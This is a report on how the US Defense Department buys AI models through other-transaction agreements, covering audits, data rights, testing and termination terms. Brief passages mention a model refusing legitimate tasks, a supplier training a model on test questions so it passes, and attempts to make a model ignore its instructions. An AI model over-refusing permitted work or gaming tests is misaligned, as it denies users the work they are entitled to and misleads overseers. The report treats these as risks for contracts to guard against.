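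The auditors could not find out why the Army had asked those three firms. The Army attributed the choice to market research by the health department, but its file contained no record of that research, so the auditors could not determine whether the award met the competition rule. They also could not check the monitoring of KPMG's work, because the health department held those files and the Army's representative no longer had access to them. The auditors did not ask the health department for its records, so some of the missing papers may exist. The pandemic explains some of the haste.

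Other awards have fared better in audits. DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD Other Transactions and the Use of Nontraditional Contractors* (2022) reviewed 34 prototype awards and concluded that agreements officers had made them in accordance with the U.S. Code, although the department needed more policies. It also recommended that, where an agreement had qualified through a nontraditional firm's promised share of the work, officials confirm after signing that the firm did that work. The later record of the audit, DoD OIG's *Audit DoD Other Transactions and Use Nontraditional Contractors and Resource Sharing*, lists that recommendation as still open.

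If officials buying an AI model don't record why they chose it or what their checks on it found, GAO may be able to reconstruct what happened only by examining the company's records, and it may not have the right to do so.

### GAO's study of AI purchases

In April 2026, GAO published a study of how agencies buy AI. GAO reviewed 13 acquisitions in depth: four at the Department of Defense, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. It analyzed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. It also spoke to the Department of Commerce, which works on standards for testing AI.

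Most of the cases were not OT agreements. Nine of the 13 came from civilian agencies, which relied mainly on ordinary contracts and orders, and one of the four defense cases was the Air Force chatbot bought through a partnership intermediary. GAO does not give the number of OT agreements among the 44 documents. The study therefore does not measure whether AI purchases go better or worse under OT agreements. It also leaves out the most prominent examples, the four awards of July 2025, which came five months after the last document in the sample. GAO looked at those awards in less depth.

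Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense does not have to. GAO chose its four defense cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, and outsiders have no comparable list.

Officials at all five agencies described problems in six areas:

- **Expertise.** Agencies had too few data scientists and engineers to write requirements and judge proposals. Officials working on veterans' benefits claims said they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier.
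- **Data and intellectual property.** Buyers found it hard to decide which rights they needed, and disaster officials could not share a model's results with their partners because they had not secured the rights.
- **Time.** Ordinary purchasing was too slow for a technology that changes every few months.
- **Requirements and contract terms.** The Maven program, which uses AI to find possible targets in imagery, began with contracts too vague to hold suppliers to account.
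- **Testing.** Officials were unsure how to test systems before purchase and afterwards, and standards officials said that well-defined universal tests do not yet exist.
- **Price.** One proposal for targeting software on Army combat vehicles asked for around $300,000 per vehicle a year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually. The Army rejected it.

These problems also arose under FAR contracts, so weak oversight of AI is not unique to OT agreements. A buyer using a FAR contract still has to decide what a model must do and how to test it.

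GAO's recommendations address whether agencies record what they learn. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs stopped using a system that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal intent, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Staff did not write down any lessons, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. The Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a damage-assessment model confused different types of dwellings, but the agency did not document the problem and kept the supplier for another 12 months.

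Officials at all four agencies whose purchases GAO reviewed said their policies did not require them to collect such lessons. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy so that buyers elsewhere could use the lessons, including contract clauses that had worked. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, had already called for sharing through a GSA website. In its 2022 strategy for responsible AI, the Department of Defense promised a toolkit with standard language for testing, monitoring and data rights, but the toolkit was reportedly still in development in September 2025.

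### What became of the recommendations

The Department of Defense has accepted nearly all of its auditors' recommendations but has been slow to act on them. In 2021 the pricing and contracting office agreed with 12 of the inspector general's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with the other. According to the KPMG review, more than two years later the office was still working on the two that dealt with competition and keeping files.

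GAO's 2022 study covered 28 consortia and found that they received nearly two thirds of prototype money from fiscal 2019 through 2021. In GAO's sample, the organizations that manage consortia charged fees ranging from 0.7 to 21.3 percent of a project's value. GAO asked the department to give its staff information on negotiating those fees. The department's revised guide of July 2023 contained general questions but no methods or examples. Officials then promised a policy memo for the fall of 2024, but GAO had still not seen it in July 2025.

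| Audit | What the auditors recommended | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| DoD OIG, April 2021 | 13 steps on tracking, competition, files, training, fees and security in consortium awards | Two, on competition and files, not yet implemented in September 2023 |
| DoD OIG, September 2022 | Among others, checking that nontraditional firms do the work promised | That one still open |
| GAO, September 2022 | Six steps on tracking money by consortium and sharing advice with contracting staff | Three open and three partly addressed in early 2025 |
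| GAO, September 2025 | Track FAR production contracts that follow prototypes; report which consortium members do the work | Both open in January 2026 |
| GAO, April 2026 | Four agencies to collect and share lessons from AI purchases | All four agencies agreed |

DoD OIG returned to the subject in September 2025, when it announced its *Audit of Prototype Other Transactions and the Use of Follow-On Production* to examine whether the department has effective processes for moving prototypes into production. It appears not to have issued a final report by early December 2026.

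## Who controls the data, the model and the outputs?

Where GAO has the right to examine a supplier's records, an auditor can read a test report. The Army needs separate data rights to pass that report to another agency, give a competitor the examples used to train a model, or keep running the model after the supplier leaves. Data rights are a licence to use, copy, change or share what the supplier delivers or develops. The government also needs to receive the material, because a licence is of little use for a file that exists only on the supplier's servers.

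### Data rights under an ordinary defense contract

In a FAR contract for custom work, the government's licence depends mainly on who paid for the development. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which contracting officers have had to follow since 1 February 2026, contains four standard licences:

| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
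|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government alone | Use and share for any purpose, and let others do the same |
| Government purpose rights | Government and company | Use freely inside the government; share outside only for government purposes |
| Limited rights (technical data) | Company alone | Use inside the government; most outside sharing needs the company's permission |
| Restricted rights (custom software) | Company alone | Run on one computer at a time, back up and modify; share outside only in narrow cases |

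Government purposes include holding a competition, so an agency with government purpose rights can give software to a rival bidder, as long as the rival uses it only for government work. These rights normally become unlimited after five years, though the parties can negotiate a different period. The government also gets unlimited rights in some material, such as the results of tests that the contract required, regardless of who paid for the product.

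Commercial software usually comes under the seller's own licence instead. The definition of commercial software includes products that need only minor modification to meet the contract, so a lightly adapted chatbot could qualify. An AI company might then give the military few rights beyond those it gives any other large customer, even under a FAR contract.

The rules also fit AI models poorly. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. The defense rules count algorithms and formulae as software but exclude databases, and a lawyer could argue that a file of weights resembles either. The National Law Review lists the ownership of fine-tuned weights, and the choice of licence for AI models, among the questions that defense contractors now face. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task.)

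Officials are supposed to trace funding to the smallest practicable part of a program, such as a single subroutine. If a company built the base model with its own money and the government paid only for fine-tuning, the company can argue that the base model is still entirely privately funded. But the fine-tuned file may mix the two so thoroughly that nobody can separate the part the government paid for.

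### What takes the place of these rules in an OT agreement

The statutes behind these licences do not apply to OT agreements, and neither does the Bayh-Dole Act on inventions. If the parties write nothing about data, the government gets, instead of government purpose rights, whatever rights ordinary copyright, patent and trade secret law gives a customer. These customer rights may include an implied permission to use what it received for the purpose it paid for.

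According to a presentation from the Association of Corporate Counsel (2019), an early version of the Department of Defense's guide to OT agreements suggested that staff follow the standard terms, meaning Bayh-Dole for inventions and the defense clauses for data. A later edition, which the department has since revised, called negotiating different rights "permissible and encouraged".

In that edition, the Department of Defense advised both sides to compare their business plans for the technology one, three and five years ahead. It told agreements officers to cover definitions, the allocation of rights, delivery and the markings on restricted files. It also advised them to consider extra rights in case the company cannot or will not continue, and a licence that widens after a set period. The department warned that it tends to keep technology long after the commercial market stops supporting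 it, but said the government typically does not need extensive rights in commercial software. The advice does not mention weights, prompts or model outputs.

In August 2025, the department published a more specific guide to intellectual property in AI programs. Trope writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a 2026 legal analysis, that the guide aims to get the department the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. Trope explains that the department usually asks for the data needed to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train its users, which does not normally include the right to upgrade the equipment. That is a serious gap for AI, because keeping a model useful often means retraining it on new data.

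According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), agencies also have wide room to set data and usage rights in a fully negotiated FAR purchase, but they often avoid this route for AI because it is slow.

### Clauses in published agreements

The patent terms in DARPA's published model agreement, *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025), closely follow Bayh-Dole. The company owns the inventions it makes during the project, and DARPA receives a "nonexclusive, nontransferable, irrevocable, paid-up license" to use them or have others use them on the government's behalf. The company must disclose an invention within four months of the inventor reporting it internally. If it misses the deadline, DARPA can demand ownership. The company must also report every year on how it is using the inventions. If either side ends the project early,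 the agreement's data article governs what happens to the data.

Another DARPA template defines "Data" as recorded information in any form, including software and trade secrets, which is broad enough to cover weights, logs and labelled examples. The template includes its own definition of government purpose rights because the one in the defense rules does not automatically apply to an OT agreement. The terms of a consortium for information warfare projects, which appear in Law Insider's *Common use of Rights in Technical Data and Computer Software Clause*, likewise refer to government purpose and limited rights "as that term is defined" in the consortium's own base agreement. Companies must mark restricted files with a notice, and the notice for government purpose rights has an expiry date.

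The terms that leading AI companies have accepted are harder to find. The Intercept (2026) used a public-records lawsuit to obtain a contract document covering OpenAI's deployment on a classified network, but in September it was still waiting for equivalent documents from the other suppliers. The OpenAI document is heavily redacted, and a company spokesperson told The Intercept that it appeared to be an earlier draft with language OpenAI had rejected. However, the request excluded drafts, and none of the released documents is marked as one. Because of the redactions and the doubt over whether it is a draft, the document is a poor guide to the data terms OpenAI signed.

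### The COVID-19 vaccine agreements

Vaccine purchases during the pandemic show that negotiators can leave the standard patent terms out of an OT agreement. The Army committed $3.4 billion through OT agreements for the pandemic response in fiscal 2021, according to GAO. Pfizer's July 2020 agreement, which paid $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, omitted the usual Bayh-Dole rights, including "march-in" rights, which let the government make a patent owner license others.

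Pfizer had a reasonable case for this because it had turned down federal development money, so the government was buying a finished product. Moderna, which did take that money, worked under FAR contracts that kept standard patent terms. It was also uncertain how much the government lost in practice, because no agency had ever used march-in rights.

An AI purchase can leave the government more dependent on its supplier than a vaccine purchase would. A delivered vaccine dose works whoever owns the patent, but an AI model on the supplier's servers is only available while the supplier provides it. Patents are also less important for AI, because companies generally protect their model weights as trade secrets. Federal law lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission and pay compensation afterwards, but that does not help an agency get weights it never received.

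### Seven things to allocate

An AI agreement has to cover the data the government provides, the model the supplier provides, and several new things that the work produces and both sides may want to keep.

If the agreement doesn't cover the data an agency gives a supplier, such as years of supply records or maintenance reports, the agency keeps its own copy but may lose control over the supplier's. According to DARPA's June 2026 training slides on OT agreements, federal employees cannot hold copyright in work they create as part of their official duties, so copyright does little to stop a supplier from reusing a staff report. Rules on classified and export-controlled information still apply. For other material, the government needs a clause on whether the supplier may train its commercial models on the data and when it must delete the data.

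According to the Mack Institute at the Wharton School, vendors of large models often want a client's data to fine-tune a model, but defense controls prevent them from licensing out a model trained on proprietary or classified data. A vendor may therefore have to maintain a separate version of its model for the military, and will probably want to charge for it.

Fine-tuning data is the examples used to teach a model a particular job, such as past supply requests paired with the plans that experienced officers would have chosen. It may be worth more to the government than the weights. Evans and Conroy, lawyers writing about AI and contractors' data rights, write that rights in a dataset can let the government build its own good model without the source code of other models trained on the same data. If the agreement doesn't cover these examples and the supplier's staff prepared them, the government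 may have paid for them without getting a copy.

The fine-tuned weights are the adapted model, and without a clause covering them, the agency may lose access when the service ends. Getting a copy does not always solve the problem, because some fine-tuning methods produce only a small add-on file that needs the original base model to work. Other methods change the whole model, so handing over the result would also hand over most of the supplier's base model.

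The base weights are usually the supplier's most valuable asset, and the supplier normally pays to develop them itself. The government would rarely get them under a FAR contract either. If the agreement doesn't address the model, the supplier could withdraw or replace the version the government tested. A commitment to keep that version running for a set time, with notice of changes, would remove much of this risk. For a critical system, the parties could have a third party hold a copy of the model and release it to the government if the supplier went out of business.

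Prompts and logs record what users asked and how the model answered. Besides helping auditors, they are valuable as training material. Evans and Conroy note that a dataset fed continually by an online AI system reflects its users' operational input. A supplier hosting the model could collect operational knowledge whenever a planner corrects a bad answer. The General Services Administration addressed this in USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. According to GAO, contract language for USAi specifies who owns the data and limits suppliers' access to chats.

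The supplier's licence may restrict what an agency does with a model's outputs, even if the supplier has no copyright in them. American copyright law protects only human authorship, so a supplier would struggle to claim copyright in text that a model wrote by itself. But commercial AI terms often bar customers from using outputs to train a competing model. An agency that accepts those terms could be unable to use its own system's past answers to prepare a replacement.

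Evaluation results are the scores and error reports from testing. Under a FAR contract for custom work, the government has unlimited rights in results from tests that the contract specified. If an OT agreement doesn't address these results, the supplier could object to the agency sharing them with another service or using them to compare the supplier's model with a rival's. The agency also needs to keep the test questions from the supplier, which could otherwise train its model to pass.

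### Two cases from GAO's study of AI purchases

Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) officials told GAO that they could not share the outputs of their damage-assessment model with other federal agencies and state partners because FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it made the award. This made the system less useful for its main purpose, disaster recovery, which state officials help run. DHS reported in February 2026 that it had retired the system, but GAO does not link the retirement to data rights.

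Officials on the Maven targeting program had trouble deciding before an award which rights they would need to keep future purchases competitive. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff on data rights and contract language. Afterwards they still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses for AI, but they wrote more specific terms on data ownership into later awards.

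GAO does not name the contracting vehicle in either case, so neither shows that an OT agreement caused the problem. FEMA missed a basic right while buying an AI service, and even Maven, a relatively experienced AI program, found the choice difficult. An OT agreement gives buyers more room to fix such problems, but only if they notice them.

Google worked on Maven but decided not to seek follow-on contracts after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Google's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which models or labelled images the Defense Department was entitled to keep.

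### Why suppliers want looser terms

A company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before the military pays, say, $5 million to fine-tune a version of it. If officials treated the whole result as jointly funded, the standard rules would let them give it to a competitor for government work and, after five years, let anyone use it commercially. The rule about tracing funding to the smallest part should protect the base model, but the company would have to win that argument.

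Such worries are one of the main reasons suppliers give for preferring OT agreements. DARPA's training slides list the government's sometimes "overreaching" approach to intellectual property among the obstacles for commercial firms. They also include the question of whether the government can realistically expect unlimited or even government purpose rights when a company has already spent heavily, and the government gets no rights from a firm that refuses to bid.

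This is a good argument against demanding the base weights, but a weaker one for leaving out the agency's own prompts, the examples it paid for or its test results, which are less likely to expose the company's main investment. The standard defense rules also forbid officials, with some exceptions, from requiring a company to give up rights in privately funded software to win an award. Commercial products already come under the seller's licence. The evidence is mostly reports from companies and officials, not a count of firms that refused contracts over data terms.

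Weak terms cause problems too, often years later. Trope cites a 2006 GAO report that found the Army and Air Force had trouble changing their maintenance plans for aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22 because they lacked the technical data rights. As a result, the services could not freely choose who would support the aircraft. This vendor lock-in can happen faster with AI because suppliers release new models every few months.

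### Moving to a rival after two years

In the Army supply-planning example, a rival offers a better base model at a lower price after two years, and the Army wants to switch. Army planners and the first supplier's staff have built a large set of labelled examples, which the supplier has used to fine-tune its model. There are also two years of logs and a set of tests. The rival will train its own model, so it needs the examples, logs and tests but has little use for the fine-tuned weights.

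If the agreement has no terms on who controls the data, model and outputs, the Army still has its original supply records, but the supplier may hold the only full copy of the examples and logs. The supplier has no clear duty to hand them over, and can charge for them or refuse. The Army could argue that it paid for the work and has an implied licence, but that would take time and might not get it the files. Because the supplier may also qualify for a production award without a new competition, staying with it is much easier than switching.

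Suppose the agreement has a weak clause that gives the government "government purpose rights in data developed under this agreement". In principle, the Army can now give the examples to the rival, since competition is a government purpose. But the clause sets no delivery date or file format and does not require the supplier to keep logs. The supplier deletes logs after 30 days and claims that it prepared some of the examples with its own money, which leaves the Army with a fair legal case but incomplete files.

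DARPA's slides describe a useful addition, deferred ordering, which lets the government wait until any point during the work, or up to three years after accepting the last item, to order technical data or software generated under the agreement. This would help the Army get examples it had not thought to request, but not logs the supplier had already deleted.

**Strong clause.** The agreement lists each item. The supplier delivers the examples and logs every quarter, and the Army may use them for any government purpose, including training another company's model. The Army owns the tests and results. The supplier cannot train its commercial models on Army data, and it must keep the current version running for six months after notice of a switch. The files arrive in a standard machine-readable format. *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, in the Air Force's JAG Reporter, recommends this because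 it reduces the work of preparing data for a model.

| | Silent agreement | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Supplier may keep the only full copy | Army has a licence, but perhaps not every file | Army has them all and can share them |
| Logs | Supplier decides | Only the last 30 days | Two years, in Army hands |
| Test results | Supplier may contest sharing | Probably usable, if the Army has a copy | Army uses them to compare both models |
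| Fine-tuned model | May stop when the service ends | May stop when the service ends | Runs for six more months |
| Likely outcome | Stay, or start again | Argue, then rebuild part of the work | Rival retrains while the old system runs |

Even under the strong clause, switching suppliers requires the rival to fine-tune its own model. The Army then has to repeat its tests, because two models trained on the same examples can make different mistakes. The first supplier may also charge more for accepting these terms. If that supplier had built the system on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the Army could also negotiate for the fine-tuned weights and run them with another host.

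The Army will get these terms most cheaply before the first award, while several companies are competing for the work. DARPA often uses the rights a company offers as one criterion for choosing a winner. After two years, the Army would be asking its only supplier to make it easier to switch to another company.

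## Which safety and testing terms get written in?

Safety terms, like data terms, are easiest to get before the first award. Section 4022 requires no safety test, so a prototype OT agreement contains only the safety requirements the two sides agree on. These can go in the work description, the payment schedule and the success criteria. Independent testing and security approval for government networks can add further checks, which depend partly on department policy.

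### Work, payment, network access and testing

The statement of work lists what the supplier must do. In the Army supply-planning example, it could require the supplier to measure how often the model underestimates a unit's fuel needs, correct the fault if the rate exceeds an agreed level, and let Army staff repeat the measurement. A duty to deliver a "safe and reliable" tool would be much harder to enforce, because the two sides could argue about what those words mean.

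The Department of Defense advises its teams to avoid burdensome requirements that could limit the solutions companies propose or rule out existing commercial products. This advice makes sense for a system's design. DARPA left the design of Global Hawk to industry but set its altitude, flight time and price. An Army team could likewise let the company choose the model and specify the error rate the model must meet.

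A milestone is an agreed point in the work at which the company gets paid. If the milestone is delivery of a test report, the company gets paid even when the results are poor, so a safety milestone should depend on passing the test. An agreement can also include incentive payments, such as the $15 million in a DARPA agreement for robots that repair satellites. But the sums in a prototype agreement may be small compared with an AI company's other income, and the government loses leverage with every payment it makes.

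Before a system runs on a government network, an official must decide that its security risks are acceptable. This decision, known as an authority to operate, is required under any type of agreement, and withholding it can stop a deployment. But it mainly concerns security, such as who can get into the system and how well it protects data, so a model that plans deliveries badly can still pass.

Independent testers, such as the Army's test command or the Pentagon's operational testing office, can check the company's results, and department policy may require such a check. A program on one of the department's acquisition pathways (sets of procedures for different kinds of purchase) must follow that pathway's policies even if it uses an OT agreement. A small prototype outside the pathways may get no independent test unless the agreement provides for one and gives the testers access to the model.

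### The success decision

The government's strongest leverage over safety is its power to decide whether the prototype succeeded. A supplier whose prototype succeeds can receive a production award without a new competition, and that award is often worth far more than the prototype. The supplier can refuse a testing clause during negotiations, but it doesn't decide whether the prototype succeeded. Congress also made success a condition of awarding production without a new competition, so the condition applies even if the negotiators never mention it.

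The U.S. Code does not define success, however. *Prototype Other Transactions*, a reference page from the Defense Acquisition University, gives the department's policy. The "responsible approving official" must declare success in writing, and every prototype agreement must state the conditions for it. At $100 million or less, the department can delegate approval authority as far down as the agreements officer, so the person who negotiated the deal may also declare it a success. Only a production award above $100 million also needs a senior official's finding, so below that level one office can run the project, judge it and award the production agreement.

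The department's definition lets a particularly favorable result count as success even if the project misses its targets. A model could therefore fail a safety metric and still qualify because it planned deliveries unexpectedly fast. To prevent this, the agreement could bar any finding of success until the model passes the named safety tests. The supplier would have no reason to object if an official ignored this clause, so the clause may be useful mainly as a written record for auditors.

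The department lets teams combine objective and subjective measures and update them between phases of a project. Updating is useful for AI because testers can turn a newly discovered failure into a new criterion, but it also allows a project team to loosen the criteria when the model performs poorly.

The agreement should state the number and type of test cases as well as the pass mark. Suppose the Army tests a planning model on 300 past problems that the supplier has never seen, and requires that the model never leave a unit without medical supplies. If the model makes no such error, the Army can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent, as long as the test problems resemble future ones. A perfect score on 30 problems would rule out only rates above about 10 percent, and showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 problems without an error.

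The success decision controls only whether the department can move to production without a new competition. If the prototype fails, the department can still hold a new competition or pay for another prototype. Software can also reach many users without a production award, since the Army could give thousands of people access to the model during a long pilot. An AI agreement therefore needs to limit users and uses until the model passes its tests.

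### The Army's augmented-reality headset

The Army moved its augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, to production before it had decided what counted as good enough. Microsoft adapted its commercial HoloLens goggles to overlay tactical information on a soldier's view. The Army bought the headset by having a commercial product adapted and then signing a production OT agreement, a route that AI purchases can also take.

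The Army made the production award in March 2021, according to MeriTalk, before it had results from its fourth major round of soldier testing, which ran from 19 to 30 April. Within months, the Army postponed issuing the headset after finding problems with it, Janes (2022) reported.

DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) examined the April test and 56 of the survey questions soldiers answered afterwards. Program officials had used soldiers' answers to improve the headset, but had never set a minimum level of user acceptance, and Army policy did not require one. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment soldiers might not want to use.

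The Army's acquisition chief called that figure misleading because it was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign governments. He also argued that user acceptance was hard to measure objectively, since fatigue, weather and habit affect soldiers' opinions. Soldiers, he said, had at first been slow to accept night vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced horses. The auditors replied that each program could set its own threshold. All three of their recommendations were still unresolved when they published the audit.

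The Army was right about the ceiling, since it spent about $1.8 billion on the program, less than a tenth of the maximum, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. The auditors' worries about the headset were justified, though. GAO reported in June 2026 that nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions did not meet soldiers' needs and would go into storage. Army officials told Task & Purpose that the headset's operational reliability was "not acceptable", a judgment they reached only after the purchase.

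Officials could easily have written and measured a requirement that soldiers shoot at least as well with the headset as with their existing equipment, without relying on opinion surveys. In 2022, testers found that soldiers hit fewer targets with the headset than with that equipment and engaged them more slowly. The Army said the headset had to meet performance measures before its operational test, but officials had scheduled that test for June 2022, more than a year after the production award.

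A firm standard might have delayed the production award until the Army had better evidence, but it would not have fixed the headset. An assistant inspector general told a House hearing in 2026 that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led the program to adopt immature technologies. Congress eventually withheld $350 million in fiscal 2022 procurement money until the Army completed operational testing and briefed the appropriations committees.

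### Terms an AI system needs

A supplier that hosts an AI model can change it overnight, which can make earlier test results out of date. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. An agreement for a weapon or for ordinary software may not address either problem.

The tests should use data the supplier has not seen. White House guidance tells agencies to keep test data out of the supplier's reach and make it as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use. FEMA officials expected their damage-assessment model to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those it had trained on, so a test using familiar regions would have overstated its accuracy elsewhere. If the supplier hosts the model during a test, its servers receive the questions, so the Army would need to ban the supplier from keeping them or hold new ones in reserve.

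The agreement should also require a new test after a model update. GSA tests the performance of the leading models considered for USAi over time, partly to judge whether newer versions justify their often much higher prices. The Army could keep the old version in service until the new one passes, but slow testing could leave planners with an outdated model. An exception for urgent security fixes, with testing soon afterwards, would reduce that risk.

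Re-testing works only if the Army knows that the system has changed. A supplier can alter the model's hidden instructions or its filters without giving the product a new name. The agreement can require a version number for the whole system, notice before any change that affects its answers, and the Army's consent to major changes. Suppliers can also offer AI that an agency did not request. One supplier of maintenance-tracking software offered GSA a chatbot as an added feature, although GSA had no defined requirement for one.

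An incident-reporting clause needs to define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. For the supply model, incidents might include a dangerous plan that reached a commander, a leak of Army data, or a successful attempt to make the model ignore its instructions. The supplier should also have to report serious faults that other customers find in the same model, since the Army might not otherwise learn of them.

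Access to logs lets investigators work out what went wrong. They need the user's request, the model's answer, the version in use and any documents the model consulted. Without the version number, they may be unable to reproduce the error.

Human review depends more on the government, because its staff use the system. The agreement can require the supplier to build in an approval step and show the data behind each recommendation. The Army has to decide which plans need approval and give reviewers enough time to check them, since an officer who approves hundreds of plans an hour is unlikely to catch many mistakes. The department's directive on autonomous weapons would not settle these questions for a supply-planning tool.

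### Maven and FEMA

Officials on the Maven targeting program told GAO that the Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the technology as quickly as possible. The program's software development method relied on weekly deliveries, but the contracts gave officials no way to hold suppliers to them. Maven now adds metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. It has also given several suppliers fairly small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

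DoD OIG's earlier *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) was more favorable. It covered four FAR contracts and one cooperative agreement that the Army awarded for Maven between September 2018 and February 2020. The contracts had performance standards and plans for checking quality. Officials met contractors every week and regularly inspected how well the algorithms performed. The evaluators judged the monitoring successful, although officials had not formally documented their methods.

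Both accounts may be accurate. GAO does not identify the contracts that lacked requirements, and they may be older than those in the 2022 review. The evaluators checked whether officials followed the contracts and the rules, so the monitoring could be sound even if the contracts required too little of the AI. Neither account concerns an OT agreement. The FAR's standard clauses did not supply AI performance requirements for Maven, and officials would have had to write them under either a FAR contract or an OT agreement.

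In response to the 2022 review, the department suggested keeping one quality plan for a whole project and agreeing on detailed criteria at the start of each development cycle. An OT agreement could do the same, which suits a model that changes every few months. The project-wide plan would need to include the minimum safety standards, or the two sides could negotiate them away over successive cycles.

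FEMA had a different problem with a generative AI tool that helped communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials could not meet their deadlines through a new contract, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. They could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award to improve it. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026, but GAO does not link this to the lack of testing. A military office in a hurry could face the same limits if it added an AI project to an existing OT agreement whose terms predate the project.

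### The people who have to write the terms

Without the FAR's standard clauses, safety terms depend on the judgment of agreements officers, and experienced ones are scarce. Officials told GAO in 2025 that they feared the shortage would worsen if demand grew while the department cut its purchasing workforce. The 2025 orders that made OT agreements the preferred route are likely to increase demand.

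Technical experts are also scarce, according to all five agencies in GAO's 2026 study. Officials buying a tool to detect unusual activity on government networks said that trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts delayed their work. They also relied on such experts to oversee the supplier after the award.

These shortages affect which terms get written. An experienced agreements officer may know to ask for a termination right but not for a re-test after each model update. An officer without technical help might also accept a weak standard. At 95 percent accuracy, for example, a model that produces 1,000 plans a day would get about 50 of them wrong. The supplier's negotiators will usually know the model's weaknesses better than the government does.

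Maven dealt with the problem by bringing in computer scientists, test officials and cybersecurity experts. A well-funded program can do this more easily than a small contracting office.

Someone also has to enforce the terms after signing. On the contracts the inspector general reviewed, the head of the Maven team served as technical monitor. The official who worked with him said AI development needed close oversight because few people in the department understood it. Offices can buy some of this oversight work, as the Army did when Project Linchpin signed a contract for testing services, but they still need staff who can understand the results and refuse a bad system.

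### Safeguards the supplier runs itself

An AI model usually comes with protections that its supplier designed for all its customers. The supplier may train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon. It may add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It may also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and suspend them.

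These safeguards can reduce harm, but unless the agreement covers them, the supplier can change or remove them without asking, and the government may not even know what they are. Without such a term, if the supplier loosens a classifier because it blocks too many harmless requests, the Army cannot claim a breach. If the agreement required the classifier to block a set share of test attacks, the Army could withhold a payment or demand a fix when it fell short.

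Safeguards and duties may also protect different people. The Army wants accurate plans and secure data. The supplier's safeguards mainly prevent misuse by customers, including the Army, and a supplier may use them to enforce its own limits on military use. A refusal that makes sense for a member of the public could interrupt a legitimate military task, such as planning the transport of explosives. The parties should test for unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous answers, and agree on who can change the settings.

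Where the model runs determines which safeguards work. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier's staff can usually monitor use and update the filters. If it runs on a classified military network, they may see little or nothing of what users ask, so the government has to monitor use unless cleared supplier staff do it.

If the supplier leaves, the effect depends on whether the government has its own copy of the model:

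| Safeguard | Supplier hosts the model | Government keeps a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | End when access to the model ends | Remain, though further training can weaken them |
| Classifiers | End when access to the model ends | Remain only if the supplier delivered them and the government can run them |
| Monitoring | Ends | Ends unless government staff or another company take over |

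In the first case, the Army loses the model and its safeguards together. The replacement may refuse different requests, so the Army's new tests would have to cover refusals as well as planning errors. In the second case, the model may keep working after some of its protections have gone. Its classifiers may also become less effective because nobody is updating them to counter new ways around them.

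To prepare for this, an agreement can require the supplier to deliver the classifiers with the model, along with instructions for running them and a record of known weaknesses. It can also require the supplier to keep reporting serious faults for a period after the work ends. Without that requirement, the supplier could discover a dangerous flaw a month after leaving and have no contractual duty to tell the Army.

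## How can either side stop the work or settle a dispute?

The parties to an OT agreement have to decide for themselves who may end it, how quickly, and what each side then owes the other, whereas standard clauses settle most of this in a FAR contract. These terms matter for AI because a supplier that leaves can take its safeguards with it.

### Ending a FAR contract

Termination for convenience lets the government end all or part of a contract without the supplier being at fault. The government can do this when ending the work is in its interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience*. The supplier is paid for the work it has done and the reasonable costs of closing down, but loses the profit it expected on the rest.

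Termination for default is harsher and requires a failure by the supplier. The contracting officer may first have to send a cure notice, which gives the supplier a set time to fix the problem. After terminating, the government can buy a replacement and charge the supplier the extra cost. If a court or board later finds that the supplier was not in default, it generally treats the termination as one for convenience.

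The government can also pause the work. Redstone Government Consulting (2025), which advises contractors, lists stop-work orders among the notices a contracting officer can issue. An order can last 90 days, after which the officer must cancel it or end the work unless both sides agree to a longer pause. A pause could suit an AI purchase because testers can investigate a fault before anyone decides the project's future.

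Suppliers generally cannot end a FAR contract on their own, and they usually have to keep working during a dispute. Crowell & Moring's *Changes Claims and Terminations* (2017), a law firm's training slides, reproduces a standard clause that lets the government order changes within the general scope of the contract. The supplier has 30 days to ask for an adjustment. If the two sides cannot agree, the supplier must still do the changed work and argue about the money afterwards. The clause excludes only changes so large that they amount to a different contract.

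Under the standard terms for commercial purchases, which include most AI, both sides must agree to a change. The government can still terminate for convenience, and the supplier must still keep working during a dispute.

The dispute follows the Contract Disputes Act. The supplier sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide a claim of $100,000 or less and may take longer on a larger one. The supplier can then appeal to a board within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the remedy is usually money and arrives long after the event.

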